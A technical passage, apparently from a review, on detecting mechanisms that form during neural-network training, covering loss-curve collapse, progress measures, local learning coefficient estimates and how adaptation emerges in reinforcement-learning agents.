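To tell whether a bend comes from the schedule, a developer needs a curve for the same schedule without the suspected event. The law from Luo and colleagues can supply one, but it requires several earlier runs at the same model size. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a smaller model instead. They divided each loss curve by its final value and plotted it against the fraction of training completed. Curves for models of different sizes nearly coincided if the schedule, the number of tokens per parameter and the timescale over which the optimiser averages its updates all matched. For an unfinished run, they chose the divisor that best aligned the section between 25% and 50% of training with the smaller model's curve.

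This comparison revealed a fault in the training of a 1.8-billion-parameter model. The raw loss rose visibly only after 90% of training, but the curve had begun to diverge from the reference at about 60%, when the job restarted on different hardware allocations. The cause was a numerical error in the code that computed the loss. After the group fixed it and restarted from before the divergence, the curve followed the reference closely.

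The same method could miss a new mechanism that formed at the same fraction of training in both models, because it would bend both curves equally and the comparison would show no difference. Random variation between seeds also limits the method. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) measures this variation as a noise floor, and a deviation smaller than that is weak evidence of a new mechanism.

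Training with several seeds shows whether an event comes from the training recipe or from a single run, but few developers could afford to train a large model ten times. It costs less to return to a checkpoint from before the alarm and continue training in two or more branches that differ in one respect, such as data order or learning rate. If a bend in the training curve disappears when the learning rate stays constant, it depended on the learning rate cut. Someone would still have to look inside the model, because the lower learning rate might have allowed a mechanism to form.

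A branch tests less variation than a new seed. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which branches from an early checkpoint could settle into different solutions, while branches from later checkpoints usually reached solutions connected by a straight line in weight space along which loss didn't rise. Even a late branch can take a lot of compute. Marin's rerun from step 160,000 used 1.07 trillion tokens, a sixth of the finished model's total, though a branch that only tests an alarm can stop soon after the alarm.

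Developers can also save checkpoints more often around the alarm in each branch, which shows how long the change took and in what order its parts appeared. They may already have some of these checkpoints. Marin saved temporary checkpoints much more often than permanent ones and deleted them as new ones arrived, so stopping the deletion when an alarm fires would preserve the most recent ones without retraining.

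## Monitors that measure a model's internals instead of its loss

A developer who has ruled out the schedule, the data and the seed as causes of a bend in the loss curve still has to look inside the model. A monitor could instead track a number computed from the model's weights or internal activity from the start of training. Unlike the loss curve, this number could in principle respond to a mechanism that barely affects the average loss, and change before the model's behaviour does. But it is hard to know what to measure while the mechanism is still forming.

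### How modular addition forms before accuracy improves

The best-understood case is grokking on modular addition, where a small transformer learns to add two numbers modulo *p*. It soon memorises its training examples, but its accuracy on new ones stays near chance for many more steps and then rises sharply.

When Nanda and colleagues analysed finished networks in 2023, they found that the networks add by trigonometry. Each number becomes an angle on a circle. For a whole number *k*, with ω = 2πk/p, a network can combine two angles using

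cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa · cos ωb − sin ωa · sin ωb

and the matching identity for the sine. It then scores each possible answer *c* by cos ω(a + b − c), which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. With p = 113 and a single *k*, the closest wrong answer scores 0.998, so combining several values of *k* makes the right answer stand out more.

Researchers who know this algorithm can build a progress measure, a number that tracks the mechanism as it forms. For example, they could keep only the part of the network's output that follows these waves and test how well it predicts the answers. In Barez and colleagues' account, the general mechanism grows gradually throughout the plateau. Test accuracy jumps when that mechanism takes over from the memorised answers, and the network then loses its memorising components.

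Accuracy can lag behind the growth of a general mechanism. Suppose that on new questions the memorising components give a wrong answer a lead of between 5 and 6 logits over the right one, while the general mechanism's contribution to the right answer grows steadily from 0 to 10 logits. No answer changes until that contribution reaches 5, and all are correct once it passes 6, so the whole jump in accuracy happens during a tenth of the mechanism's growth.

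The idea of two competing circuits also implied that a network that had learned the general rule would go back to memorising if researchers continued training it on too few examples. Later experiments confirmed this.

Grokking is still an unusual setting. Researchers can cause or prevent it by changing the size of the initial weights, and they see it almost only on closed tasks such as arithmetic. Language models train on far more data, with different weight decay and fewer passes over each text. Barez and colleagues note that no study has shown that the quantitative conclusions from grokking hold in large-scale training.

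### Recall circuits that form during a plateau

A 2025 study by Zucchet and colleagues found a similar order of events in factual learning. According to Barez and colleagues, performance stayed on a long plateau that depended on how often different entities appeared in the data. Attention circuits for recalling facts formed during this plateau, and performance then improved rapidly. A monitor that tracked only performance would have detected the change after the circuits had formed.

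The grammatical attention structure in BERT also formed before the model's grammar improved. These cases show that an internal measure can give advance warning, but in each case the researchers knew which structure to look for.

### Why the measure usually comes after the mechanism

Researchers usually design a progress measure by reverse-engineering the finished mechanism, and then apply the measure to earlier checkpoints. To use such a measure while a network is learning modular addition, a developer would need to know in advance that the algorithm uses waves, but not the values of *k*, because they could track all 56 distinct frequencies for p = 113.

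A measure designed for a known mechanism can be useful on later training runs. Induction-head scores, for example, work on any transformer in which someone expects induction heads to form. But a developer worried about unfamiliar abilities needs a measure for mechanisms that nobody has yet analysed.

A model's internal representation of a concept can also change during training. A probe or other detector trained at one checkpoint performs worse on another, because the later model may encode the same information along different directions. Barez and colleagues warn that this drift can produce false positives when researchers compare checkpoints. The components that carry out an algorithm can change too, even if the algorithm stays the same. A monitor tied to particular heads or directions could therefore indicate that one mechanism had disappeared and another had formed when neither had happened.

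Some transitions might have no internal precursor. Lavie and colleagues suggest this for copying, although their theory describes finished networks, not the course of a single run.

### The local learning coefficient

POLCA splits the loss into many directions, so researchers don't have to name a mechanism in advance. The local learning coefficient, λ, instead summarises the shape of the loss around a model's current weights. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which different weights can produce the same behaviour.

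Let θ* be a set of weights at a local minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, and leaving aside logarithmic factors,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

If λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly as the loss allowance ε falls, because many changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. In this theory, such a solution counts as simpler. The table shows how the volume changes when ε falls to a hundredth of its value.

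| Loss near the minimum | λ | Volume shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| x⁴ | 1/4 | 3.2 |
| x² | 1/2 | 10 |
| Sum of 8 squares, in a model with 10 weights | 4 | 100 million |
| Sum of 10 squares, in a model with 10 weights | 5 | 10 billion |

The link to phase changes comes from Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and updates it as data arrive. For large *n*, the theory says that after *n* examples the most probable region is roughly the one with the smallest

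n · L + λ · ln n

where *L* is the region's loss per example. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 nats lower than a simple one, but a λ that is 20 higher. The two are equally probable after about 19,800 examples. At 19,300 examples the complex solution has a probability of only about 1%, and by 20,300 it has 99%. A steady supply of data therefore produces a sudden change of solution.

Ordinary training moves one set of weights in small steps and does not compare all possible settings as Bayesian learning does. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, acknowledged in the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that nobody has rigorously justified extending the theory from Bayesian learning to gradient descent. Researchers use the theory to predict what training might look like and then check those predictions.

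### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Researchers cannot directly measure a volume in a space with millions of dimensions, so they sample it using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. This method starts from a checkpoint and takes many small steps, each combining a push towards lower loss, random noise and a pull back towards the checkpoint.

If the sampler works well, it visits weights whose loss is *K* above the minimum with a probability proportional to e^(−tK), where *t* is a constant that the researchers choose. When the volume grows as ε^λ, the average of *K* under this rule is

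∫ K · K^(λ−1) e^(−tK) dK / ∫ K^(λ−1) e^(−tK) dK = λ/t

Multiplying the average rise in loss by *t* therefore gives an estimate of λ:

estimate = t · (average loss of the samples − loss at the checkpoint)

Researchers have checked the method on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, because mathematicians can calculate the true coefficient for these networks. Murfet told AXRP that the estimates were surprisingly accurate, but that there is basically no way to know whether estimates for language models are also accurate. He trusts changes in the coefficient more than its absolute value.

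### Stages that the loss curve does not separate

Hoogland, Murfet and colleagues applied the coefficient to two kinds of small transformer. One was a language model with 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads, modelled on those in the 2022 induction-head study. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression from examples in its prompt. They estimated λ at each checkpoint and placed a boundary between stages wherever its curve stopped rising or falling. They then used separate tests of the models' behaviour and structure to identify what happened in each stage.

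| Stage | Language model | Regression model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learns which token tends to follow which | Learns to predict the average answer, zero |
| 2 | Learns longer common phrases and uses token positions | Learns regression from the prompt |
| 3 | Begins the induction circuit with previous-token heads | Output layer and normalisation layers simplify |
| 4 | Completes the induction circuit | Simplification spreads to earlier layers and position information |
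| 5 | Settles into its final state | Settles into its final state |

The coefficient fell during the third stage of the language model's training and during the third and fourth stages of the regression model's. In these stages the loss stayed fairly constant while the network's structure changed, so they are the clearest cases of changes that the loss curve did not show. Other stages left slight traces in the loss. AXRP's interviewer remarked that the language model's stages were a little visible there, and Murfet agreed, but said that interpreting such small bumps without the other measurements would be like reading tea leaves.

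These turning points are easy to misread. The researchers associate a rising coefficient with new structure and a falling one with simplification, which matches what happened in the regression model. But in the language model, the coefficient fell while the first part of the induction circuit was forming, and they could not explain why. An alarm triggered only by rises would have missed the start of that circuit. An alarm triggered by every turning point would have caught it, but would also have flagged the simplifications, which gave the regression model no new ability.

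The estimates also violate an assumption of the theory, which defines λ at a point where the loss has no slope. A language model in the middle of training is rarely at such a point. The group's working hypothesis is that the model may be at such a point for part of its data. Murfet also mentioned preliminary results from GPT-2 Small, which seemed to go through similar stages. Researchers have since applied the coefficient to agents trained with reinforcement learning.

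### One coefficient per attention head

Many parts of a large model may change at once, so a single number for the whole network could average those changes together, much as the loss does. George Wang and colleagues therefore estimated λ for one attention head at a time, letting the sampler change only that head's weights. They could also compute the loss on one type of text, such as computer code, to see what a head specialised in.

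In a two-layer language model, the attention heads' coefficient curves moved apart during training, and heads with similar functions had similar curves. Heads with high coefficients tended to memorise many multigrams (common groups of tokens that may have other tokens between them), while heads with lower coefficients tended to follow simple rules, such as induction or matching brackets. On code, disturbing the second-layer multigram heads raised the loss much less than disturbing the induction heads did.

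The analysis uncovered a multigram circuit that nobody had described before. This is the best evidence that the coefficient can reveal an unfamiliar mechanism, because the researchers did not have to specify a type of head in advance, as they would for an induction score. They still had to examine the heads to determine their function. Barez and colleagues add that the method takes a lot of computation and has so far been demonstrated only on toy models.

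In a model with 1,000 heads, a false-alarm rate of 1% per head would also produce about ten false alarms at every checkpoint.

### Estimation noise that hides a turn

*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) examines two problems with estimates of the local learning coefficient. The first is that the standard formula needs the loss at a local minimum, but a checkpoint from the middle of training may not have reached one. Samples can then have a lower average loss than the checkpoint, which makes the estimate negative.

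An alternative formula uses the variance of the sampled losses. Under the sampling rule above, the variance of *K* is λ/t², so multiplying it by t² also gives λ, without any need to know the minimum. But this formula responds to slopes too. If the loss is a perfectly straight slope of steepness *g*, and the pull towards the checkpoint keeps the samples within a typical distance *h* in each direction, the two estimates are

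from the average: −t²h²g²

from the variance: +t²h²g²

Neither estimate measures complexity, because a straight slope has no valley. If either one changed, a developer would need to check whether the slope at the checkpoint had changed rather than the complexity.

The second problem is noise. Researchers compute each sampled loss on a small batch of data, so the losses vary even when the weights stay the same. Cai measured this variation by evaluating the same weights on several batches, then subtracted it from the total variance.

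The correction made a large difference in five small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. At epoch 40, noise accounted for 77.5% of the uncorrected variance, which fell in every run between epochs 40 and 100. The corrected measure fell early, reached a low point in the middle of training and then rose. This pattern appeared in 19 of the 20 combinations of five runs and four choices of *h*.

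A monitor using the uncorrected measure would have missed a turn that recurred across runs. Cai's correction removes noise in the loss measurements, but not errors caused by a sampler that explores the wrong weights. The runs also used small networks and a simple task, so the size of the correction could be quite different in a language model.

### Which examples change together

A later method from the same research programme looks for transitions in the relationships between examples. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, sampled weights around each checkpoint and measured how the losses on pairs of examples varied together. If two solutions have probabilities π and 1 − π, the switch between them contributes

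π(1 − π) · Δᵢ · Δⱼ

to this covariance, where Δᵢ and Δⱼ are the differences between the solutions' losses on the two examples. If both differences are 2 nats, the contribution is 0.19 when π is 0.05 and 1 when π is 0.5. The theory therefore predicts a peak in the middle of a transition, which is largest for the examples on which the two solutions differ most.

The group tested this on a small linear network that learned a hierarchy of living things. Training on a dog helped the network with sparrows while it was learning to separate animals from plants, but hurt once it was learning to separate mammals from birds. The measure peaked when the network began learning each new distinction. In retraining experiments, removing an example did the most damage when its measured influence was greatest.

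A peak comes with a list of affected examples, which suggests to developers where to look for the mechanism. In language models, however, Lee and colleagues matched the changes to transitions researchers already knew about.

### Are the stages separate at all?

One critic of singular learning theory has tentatively argued for a simpler explanation of the language model's stages, in which some abilities depend on others. A model cannot use longer phrases until it can use token positions, and it cannot complete an induction circuit without a previous-token head. Learning several dependent parts produces S-shaped curves, as in the two-part model, and the stages reflect when each part becomes available. On this view, the phases are only roughly discrete, and each takes up a large share of training on a logarithmic axis.

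The critic's argument about large models matters more for monitoring. The behaviours that developers care about most may form diffusely across a large share of the weights, or through a huge number of tiny transitions of different sizes that average out. Either way, the coefficient would show no clear stage. The critic also points out that researchers could have discovered the small model's abilities by testing for them directly.

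Researchers in the programme reply that the theory also made a less obvious prediction, that a network should sometimes become simpler while its loss hardly changes. They argued this from the formula above in 2023, before they published the study, and then found three such stages. A developer could have detected these stages with another measure, such as the size of the normalisation weights, but would have had little reason to choose it from thousands of possible measures.

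This is a good answer to the claim that dependent parts explain everything, because S-curves describe how a network adds parts, not why it later simplifies. It is weaker for the stages when the induction circuit forms. Deep linear networks learn in steps because their layers multiply together, and the estimated coefficient jumps at those steps. Both accounts can therefore describe the same event, so finding a stage does not show which is right.

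Murfet told AXRP that a large model might be learning one structure in stages while it steadily memorises the names of US presidents, so the overall loss would have no plateau. He thinks transitions that affect every part of a model are probably rare, and that most stages would involve only some of the weights and some of the data. His research programme uses the per-head coefficient to try to find these local stages. It should help if a mechanism is concentrated in a few heads, but much less if hundreds of heads each change slightly. Murfet said it remains unclear whether phases and phase transitions matter in very large models.

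### Evidence gathered after the event

Barez and colleagues judge that nearly all demonstrations of early warning from a model's internals are retrospective. Researchers find a mechanism in the finished model, design a measure for it and show that the measure changed early. Research on the local learning coefficient has the same weakness, since researchers match its turning points to events they identified after training.

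Matches of this kind can arise by chance. Suppose a curve has four turning points, and researchers count an event as a match if it falls within 5% of the run's length before or after any of them. If these windows do not overlap, they cover 40% of training, so an event at a random time has a 40% chance of matching. Researchers who can also choose how to smooth the curve, or which events to compare it with, have more chances to find a match.

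Researchers have made actual forecasts for narrower questions. Biderman and colleagues tried to predict whether a model would memorise particular texts, using smaller models and partly trained versions of the model itself. They argued that misses were more serious than false alarms, because a miss would lead a developer to pay for a full training run and get a model that leaked the text, while a false alarm would waste only a cheap trial run. Snell and colleagues used small models to predict whether an ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computation.

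Developers would also need to act on an alarm. Barez and colleagues describe a loop with four steps:

1. Measure a chosen quantity at successive checkpoints.
2. Set its acceptable range in advance, along with the response if it leaves that range.
3. Intervene when it does, for example by changing the data or returning to an earlier checkpoint.
4. Test whether the unwanted ability has gone and stays away during further training.

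The closest example comes from fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an already trained model. Researchers can find a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy, watch for movement along it, and steer the model to limit the change. This works with traits described beforehand. Barez and colleagues found no published system that carries out this whole process at scale.

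### What a prospective test would involve

In a prospective test, developers would fix the measure, the checkpoints and the alarm threshold before training began. They would also state how soon after an alarm the new mechanism or ability had to appear. They would leave any earlier runs used to choose the threshold out of the results. A separate team that could not see the alarms would use ablations and behavioural tests to establish what had formed and when.

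The test would need runs in which the mechanism could not form, so that any alarm for it would be false. For induction heads, developers could use standard one-layer transformers or the very short training sequences on which Aoyama and colleagues found no such heads. Other runs could include a sudden cut in the learning rate or a change in the data, to check whether the internal measure reacts to the same disturbances as the loss.

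A test of such a monitor would have to count both missed mechanisms and false alarms. Suppose the runs contain 200 intervals between checkpoints, and new mechanisms form in ten of them. The monitor raises an alarm in eight of those ten and in 19 of the other 190. A report that covered only the ten intervals with new mechanisms would give a detection rate of 80% but omit that 19 of the 27 alarms, or 70%, were false.

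A handful of successes would not be enough either, because a monitor that detects only 55% of new mechanisms still has about a 5% chance of detecting five out of five. Ruling out a detection rate below 95% with the same confidence would require 59 detections out of 59.

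## Evidence from reinforcement-learning agents

Most of the models described so far learned from a fixed set of text or examples. In reinforcement learning, a network called an agent chooses actions in an environment, such as a game, and training adjusts its weights so that it collects more reward. After training on many games, some agents get better at an unfamiliar game while they play it, even though their weights no longer change. This is a form of learning-to-learn in which the agent learns from its past actions and rewards, as other models learn from the examples in a prompt.

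### How reward can train an agent to adapt

*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes two nested loops. The outer loop is training, which changes the weights over many tasks. The inner loop is the trained agent's adaptation within one task. A trial is one attempt at a task, and an episode is a series of trials at the same task, though some researchers swap the two terms. The game restarts with each trial, but the agent remembers its observations, actions and rewards for the whole episode.

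Suppose a prize worth one point is behind one of two doors and stays there for five trials. An agent that ignores its memory can expect 2.5 points, while one that uses its memory can expect 4.5, because after the first trial it knows where the prize is. Rewarding the total score therefore favours weights that store and use earlier experience, even without a separate reward for learning.

The best-known large example is AdA, a DeepMind agent described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023). AdA moves through a simulated 3D world where bringing two objects together can replace them with a new one. Some of the rules for combining objects are hidden, and some destroy objects the agent needs, so it has to experiment. The rules were inspired by Alchemy, the potion game used in the staging study described earlier.

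### Separating adaptation from average reward

To measure adaptation, Bauer and colleagues gave AdA between one and 13 trials at each of 1,000 unseen tasks and scored only the last trial. The one-trial score measures how well the agent does without experience of the task, so any improvement with more trials shows adaptation. AdA improved on more than 80% of the tasks.

If an agent's input shows that more trials will follow, the agent might explore in the first trial and score lower, which would exaggerate its improvement from the first trial to the last. AdA received the number of trials as an input, but its first-trial scores were almost identical in one-trial and eight-trial episodes.

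Average reward mixes initial skill with improvement. So does in-context regret, which Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, define over *T* trials as

regret = T · J* − expected total reward

where J* is the best achievable average reward per trial. Let J* be 1 and *T* be 3. An agent that scores 0.6 every time and one that scores 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9 both have a regret of 1.2, but only the second improves.

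Comparing rewards across trials can also miss adaptation. In one test in *METTA* (2026), a memory-based agent had to work out a target velocity. Its rewards were high from the first trial and then stayed level, apparently because it inferred the velocity before that trial ended. If an agent's rewards don't improve between trials, it may therefore not be adapting, or it may be adapting very quickly.

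### Why reward curves are harder to read than loss curves

An agent's actions determine which situations it meets, so a small change in behaviour can change its training data, whereas a language model's predictions usually don't affect the text it trains on.

Suppose a blue door is worth 10 points in every game and all the other doors are worth 1. An agent that opens the blue door once in 1,000 attempts averages about 1.0 points. After one lucky discovery, training raises that rate to 90%, and the average jumps to 9.1. The agent could already open doors, so training has only changed which door it prefers. The timing of the jump is also mostly luck. About 5% of runs would find the blue door within 51 attempts, and another 5% would still not have found it after 3,000.

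The opposite error occurs when the tasks get harder. In the second example in the table, the average reward falls slightly while the agent becomes much better at adapting. Both examples use episodes of two trials.

| Example | First trial | Last trial | Average reward | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue door, before the discovery | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Blue door, after the discovery | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 0 |
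| Easy tasks, early in training | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| Hard tasks, later in training | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

AdA's training made tasks harder in this way. One selection method tested the agent ten times on each candidate task and rejected those it already did well on. Another kept an archive of the 1,000 tasks on which the agent's last trial seemed to leave the most room for improvement. Under both methods, the tasks became more complex as the agent improved. Total rewards also can't be compared between tasks, because the agent earns reward for every moment it satisfies the goal. Bauer and colleagues therefore used a fixed set of test tasks and divided each score by the best last-trial reward of a version of AdA trained further on those tasks.

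The training method can itself cause plateaus. Lin and colleagues sampled a group of episodes for each task and reinforced those that did better than the group's average. If every episode in a group fails, there is nothing to reinforce. With eight episodes in a group and a 1% chance of success in each, the agent would learn nothing from 92% of groups, and reward could stay flat until a rare success.

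### Stages of regret and complexity

The most detailed evidence of stages in reinforcement learning comes from Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They extended singular learning theory from loss to regret, which for a single policy (a rule for choosing actions) is the gap between the best possible expected reward and its own. In their idealised version of training, the trade-off described in the previous section applies with regret in place of loss. A better but more complex policy takes over from a simpler one at the number of games *n** for which

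n* / ln n* = Δλ / ΔG

where Δλ is the increase in the local learning coefficient, λ, and ΔG is the regret saved. The theory thus predicts sudden drops in regret, each with a rise in λ.

The proof covers environments without randomness after the start, if the network can represent an optimal policy. It needs a further condition for the imperfect policies at intermediate stages, which researchers have to check case by case. As with loss, the link to gradient descent remains unproven.

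The group tested the prediction on a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of games and in a random place in the rest. The mouse earned one point for reaching it, reduced by 2% for every extra step. There are only 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly. They estimated the coefficient in 25 runs with different seeds, 23 of which went through all three stages:

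| Stage | What the mouse does | Average coefficient | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Regret stayed roughly level within each stage and fell quickly between stages, and the coefficient rose each time regret fell. The overall size of the weights increased steadily, so it does not explain these sudden changes.

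The coefficient also declined gradually during the third stage of every run, while regret stayed the same and the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as the network developing a simpler representation of the same policy. They did not trace the circuits involved, so the decline alone does not show whether one mechanism replaced another.

In a second test, they estimated the coefficient using only games with the cheese in the corner. The stage 2 and stage 3 policies are both perfect in those games, so regret is zero before and after the switch. The coefficient still often spiked or changed slope at the switch. A developer with only those games could have used it to detect a change that did not appear in the regret curve for the same games. But the estimates varied much more within and between runs than in the main experiment. They also did not count spikes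 at other times, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

Such estimates are also harder to make for regret than for loss, because regret has a maximum, while a language model's loss can keep rising as its predictions get worse. If the sampler moves into a region of useless policies, their regret is all similar and gives little information about the shape of the landscape.

The number of stages depended on the settings. The mouse skipped the second stage when each extra step reduced the reward by 1% instead of 2% and the cheese was in a random place in 60% or 70% of games.

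This experiment shows that reward can produce stagewise learning. However, the mouse had no memory, so it could not use its experience in one trial to do better in the next. None of the stages therefore marks the start of learning-to-learn.

### Training curves of agents that adapt

AdA has a memory, and Bauer and colleagues published curves of its median last-trial score over training, for episodes of one trial and of 13. A reader could look for the onset of adaptation where the two curves separate, but the team used the curves to compare ways of choosing tasks. They did not date the onset or link it to a change inside the network. In their comparison of model sizes, improvement had slowed but not stopped by the end of training, which does not show whether adaptation began suddenly.

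The median score can jump even when the agent learns steadily. Suppose an agent learns to adapt to 1,000 test tasks one at a time, at a steady rate, and the last-trial score on each task rises from 0.1 to 0.8 once the agent has learned that task. The mean rises steadily, but the median stays at 0.1 until the agent has learned half the tasks, then jumps to 0.8. The 20th percentile, which the team also reports, jumps only after the agent has learned 80% of them. Real scores are more varied, which would make these jumps less sudden.

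AdA also spent its first four billion training steps partly imitating a smaller agent that had already trained without a teacher. Some of AdA's ability to adapt may have come from imitating this agent, so the point in training when the ability appeared may not show when reward alone would have produced it.

Later work also leaves it unclear when in training agents begin to adapt from one trial to the next. Lin and colleagues trained language models on five games, including Minesweeper and Wordle, with three trials per episode, then tested them on two unseen games, maze navigation and the code-breaking game Mastermind. Their 14-billion-parameter model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on these, and larger models did better than smaller ones. But the scores for successive trials come from finished models, so they don't show when the models began to adapt. A curve of the training reward could not show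 this either, because the reward was the number of trials solved. An agent that solved the first two trials got the same reward as one that solved the last two.

*METTA* reports a rapid rise in success rate during training on long tasks with rare rewards. But finding rewards more often can raise the success rate even if an agent's ability to learn from earlier trials stays the same.

### Exploration without a reward for exploring

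To adapt to a new task, an agent often has to explore, choosing actions for the information they might bring. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested whether this could arise in an agent trained only to maximise reward. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to predict the value of each action, with no bonus for trying new ones. In one environment, the agent repeatedly chose among three options with unknown payoffs. In the other, it crossed a grid with holes to reach a goal. The table gives its reward on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is play with full knowledge of the task:

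| Condition | Three options | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Each task lasts 30 trials on average, memory of 1,024 tokens | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| New task after every trial | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Training ignores rewards from later trials | Little change | 0.41 |

With three options, performance collapsed only when the memory shrank to 32 tokens. Repeated tasks and enough memory were therefore necessary in both environments. The last row surprised the researchers, who had expected exploration to depend on its payoff in later trials. They suggest, but have not established, that the model's value predictions vary with the details of its history, much as if it were drawing random guesses from its uncertainty about each option. If they are right, exploratory behaviour could appear without a separate circuit for seeking information.

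The agent learned from random actions recorded beforehand, so a lucky discovery during training could not change its training data. Luck still mattered in testing, where the agent sometimes found the goal early by chance and stopped exploring. High reward is also only indirect evidence of exploration, though the agent did visit a wider range of squares in early trials than in later ones. The researchers compared trained agents, so their results show what exploration requires but not when or how suddenly it forms.

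### The mechanisms inside a trained agent

*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that if an agent with frozen weights improves as its history grows, its network must be running some reinforcement-learning process. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) looked for that process in a three-layer transformer. The model received a record of exploration in a new maze and had to choose the best move from a given position.

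In a square grid, the network computed where each position was and the angle from its current position to the goal. In branching mazes, it marked remembered moves on the path between the entrance and the goal. If its current position was on that path, it used the marks to choose a branch; otherwise, it went back towards the entrance.

Neither method matches the standard ones, which are learning values and planning a route. An agent that learns values would estimate future reward throughout the maze, but in the branching mazes the researchers could read such estimates only within two or three steps of the goal. An agent that plans a route when it has to move would use its memories of the positions between it and the goal, but the network still chose correctly when the researchers blocked access to those memories. A developer who watched for value estimates or route planning could have missed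 the mechanisms this network used.

Fang and Rajan trained the network on correct moves instead of reward, and their main analysis covers the finished model. Their tests for position, angle and marked moves could serve as progress measures if applied to successive checkpoints of an agent trained by reward. Researchers could then compare the results with the agent's first-trial and last-trial scores on a fixed set of unseen tasks.

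Nobody has published such a comparison for AdA or the later systems described here. Without knowing when the internal mechanism formed during training, researchers cannot yet estimate a miss rate or a false-alarm rate for agents that learn to adapt through reward.
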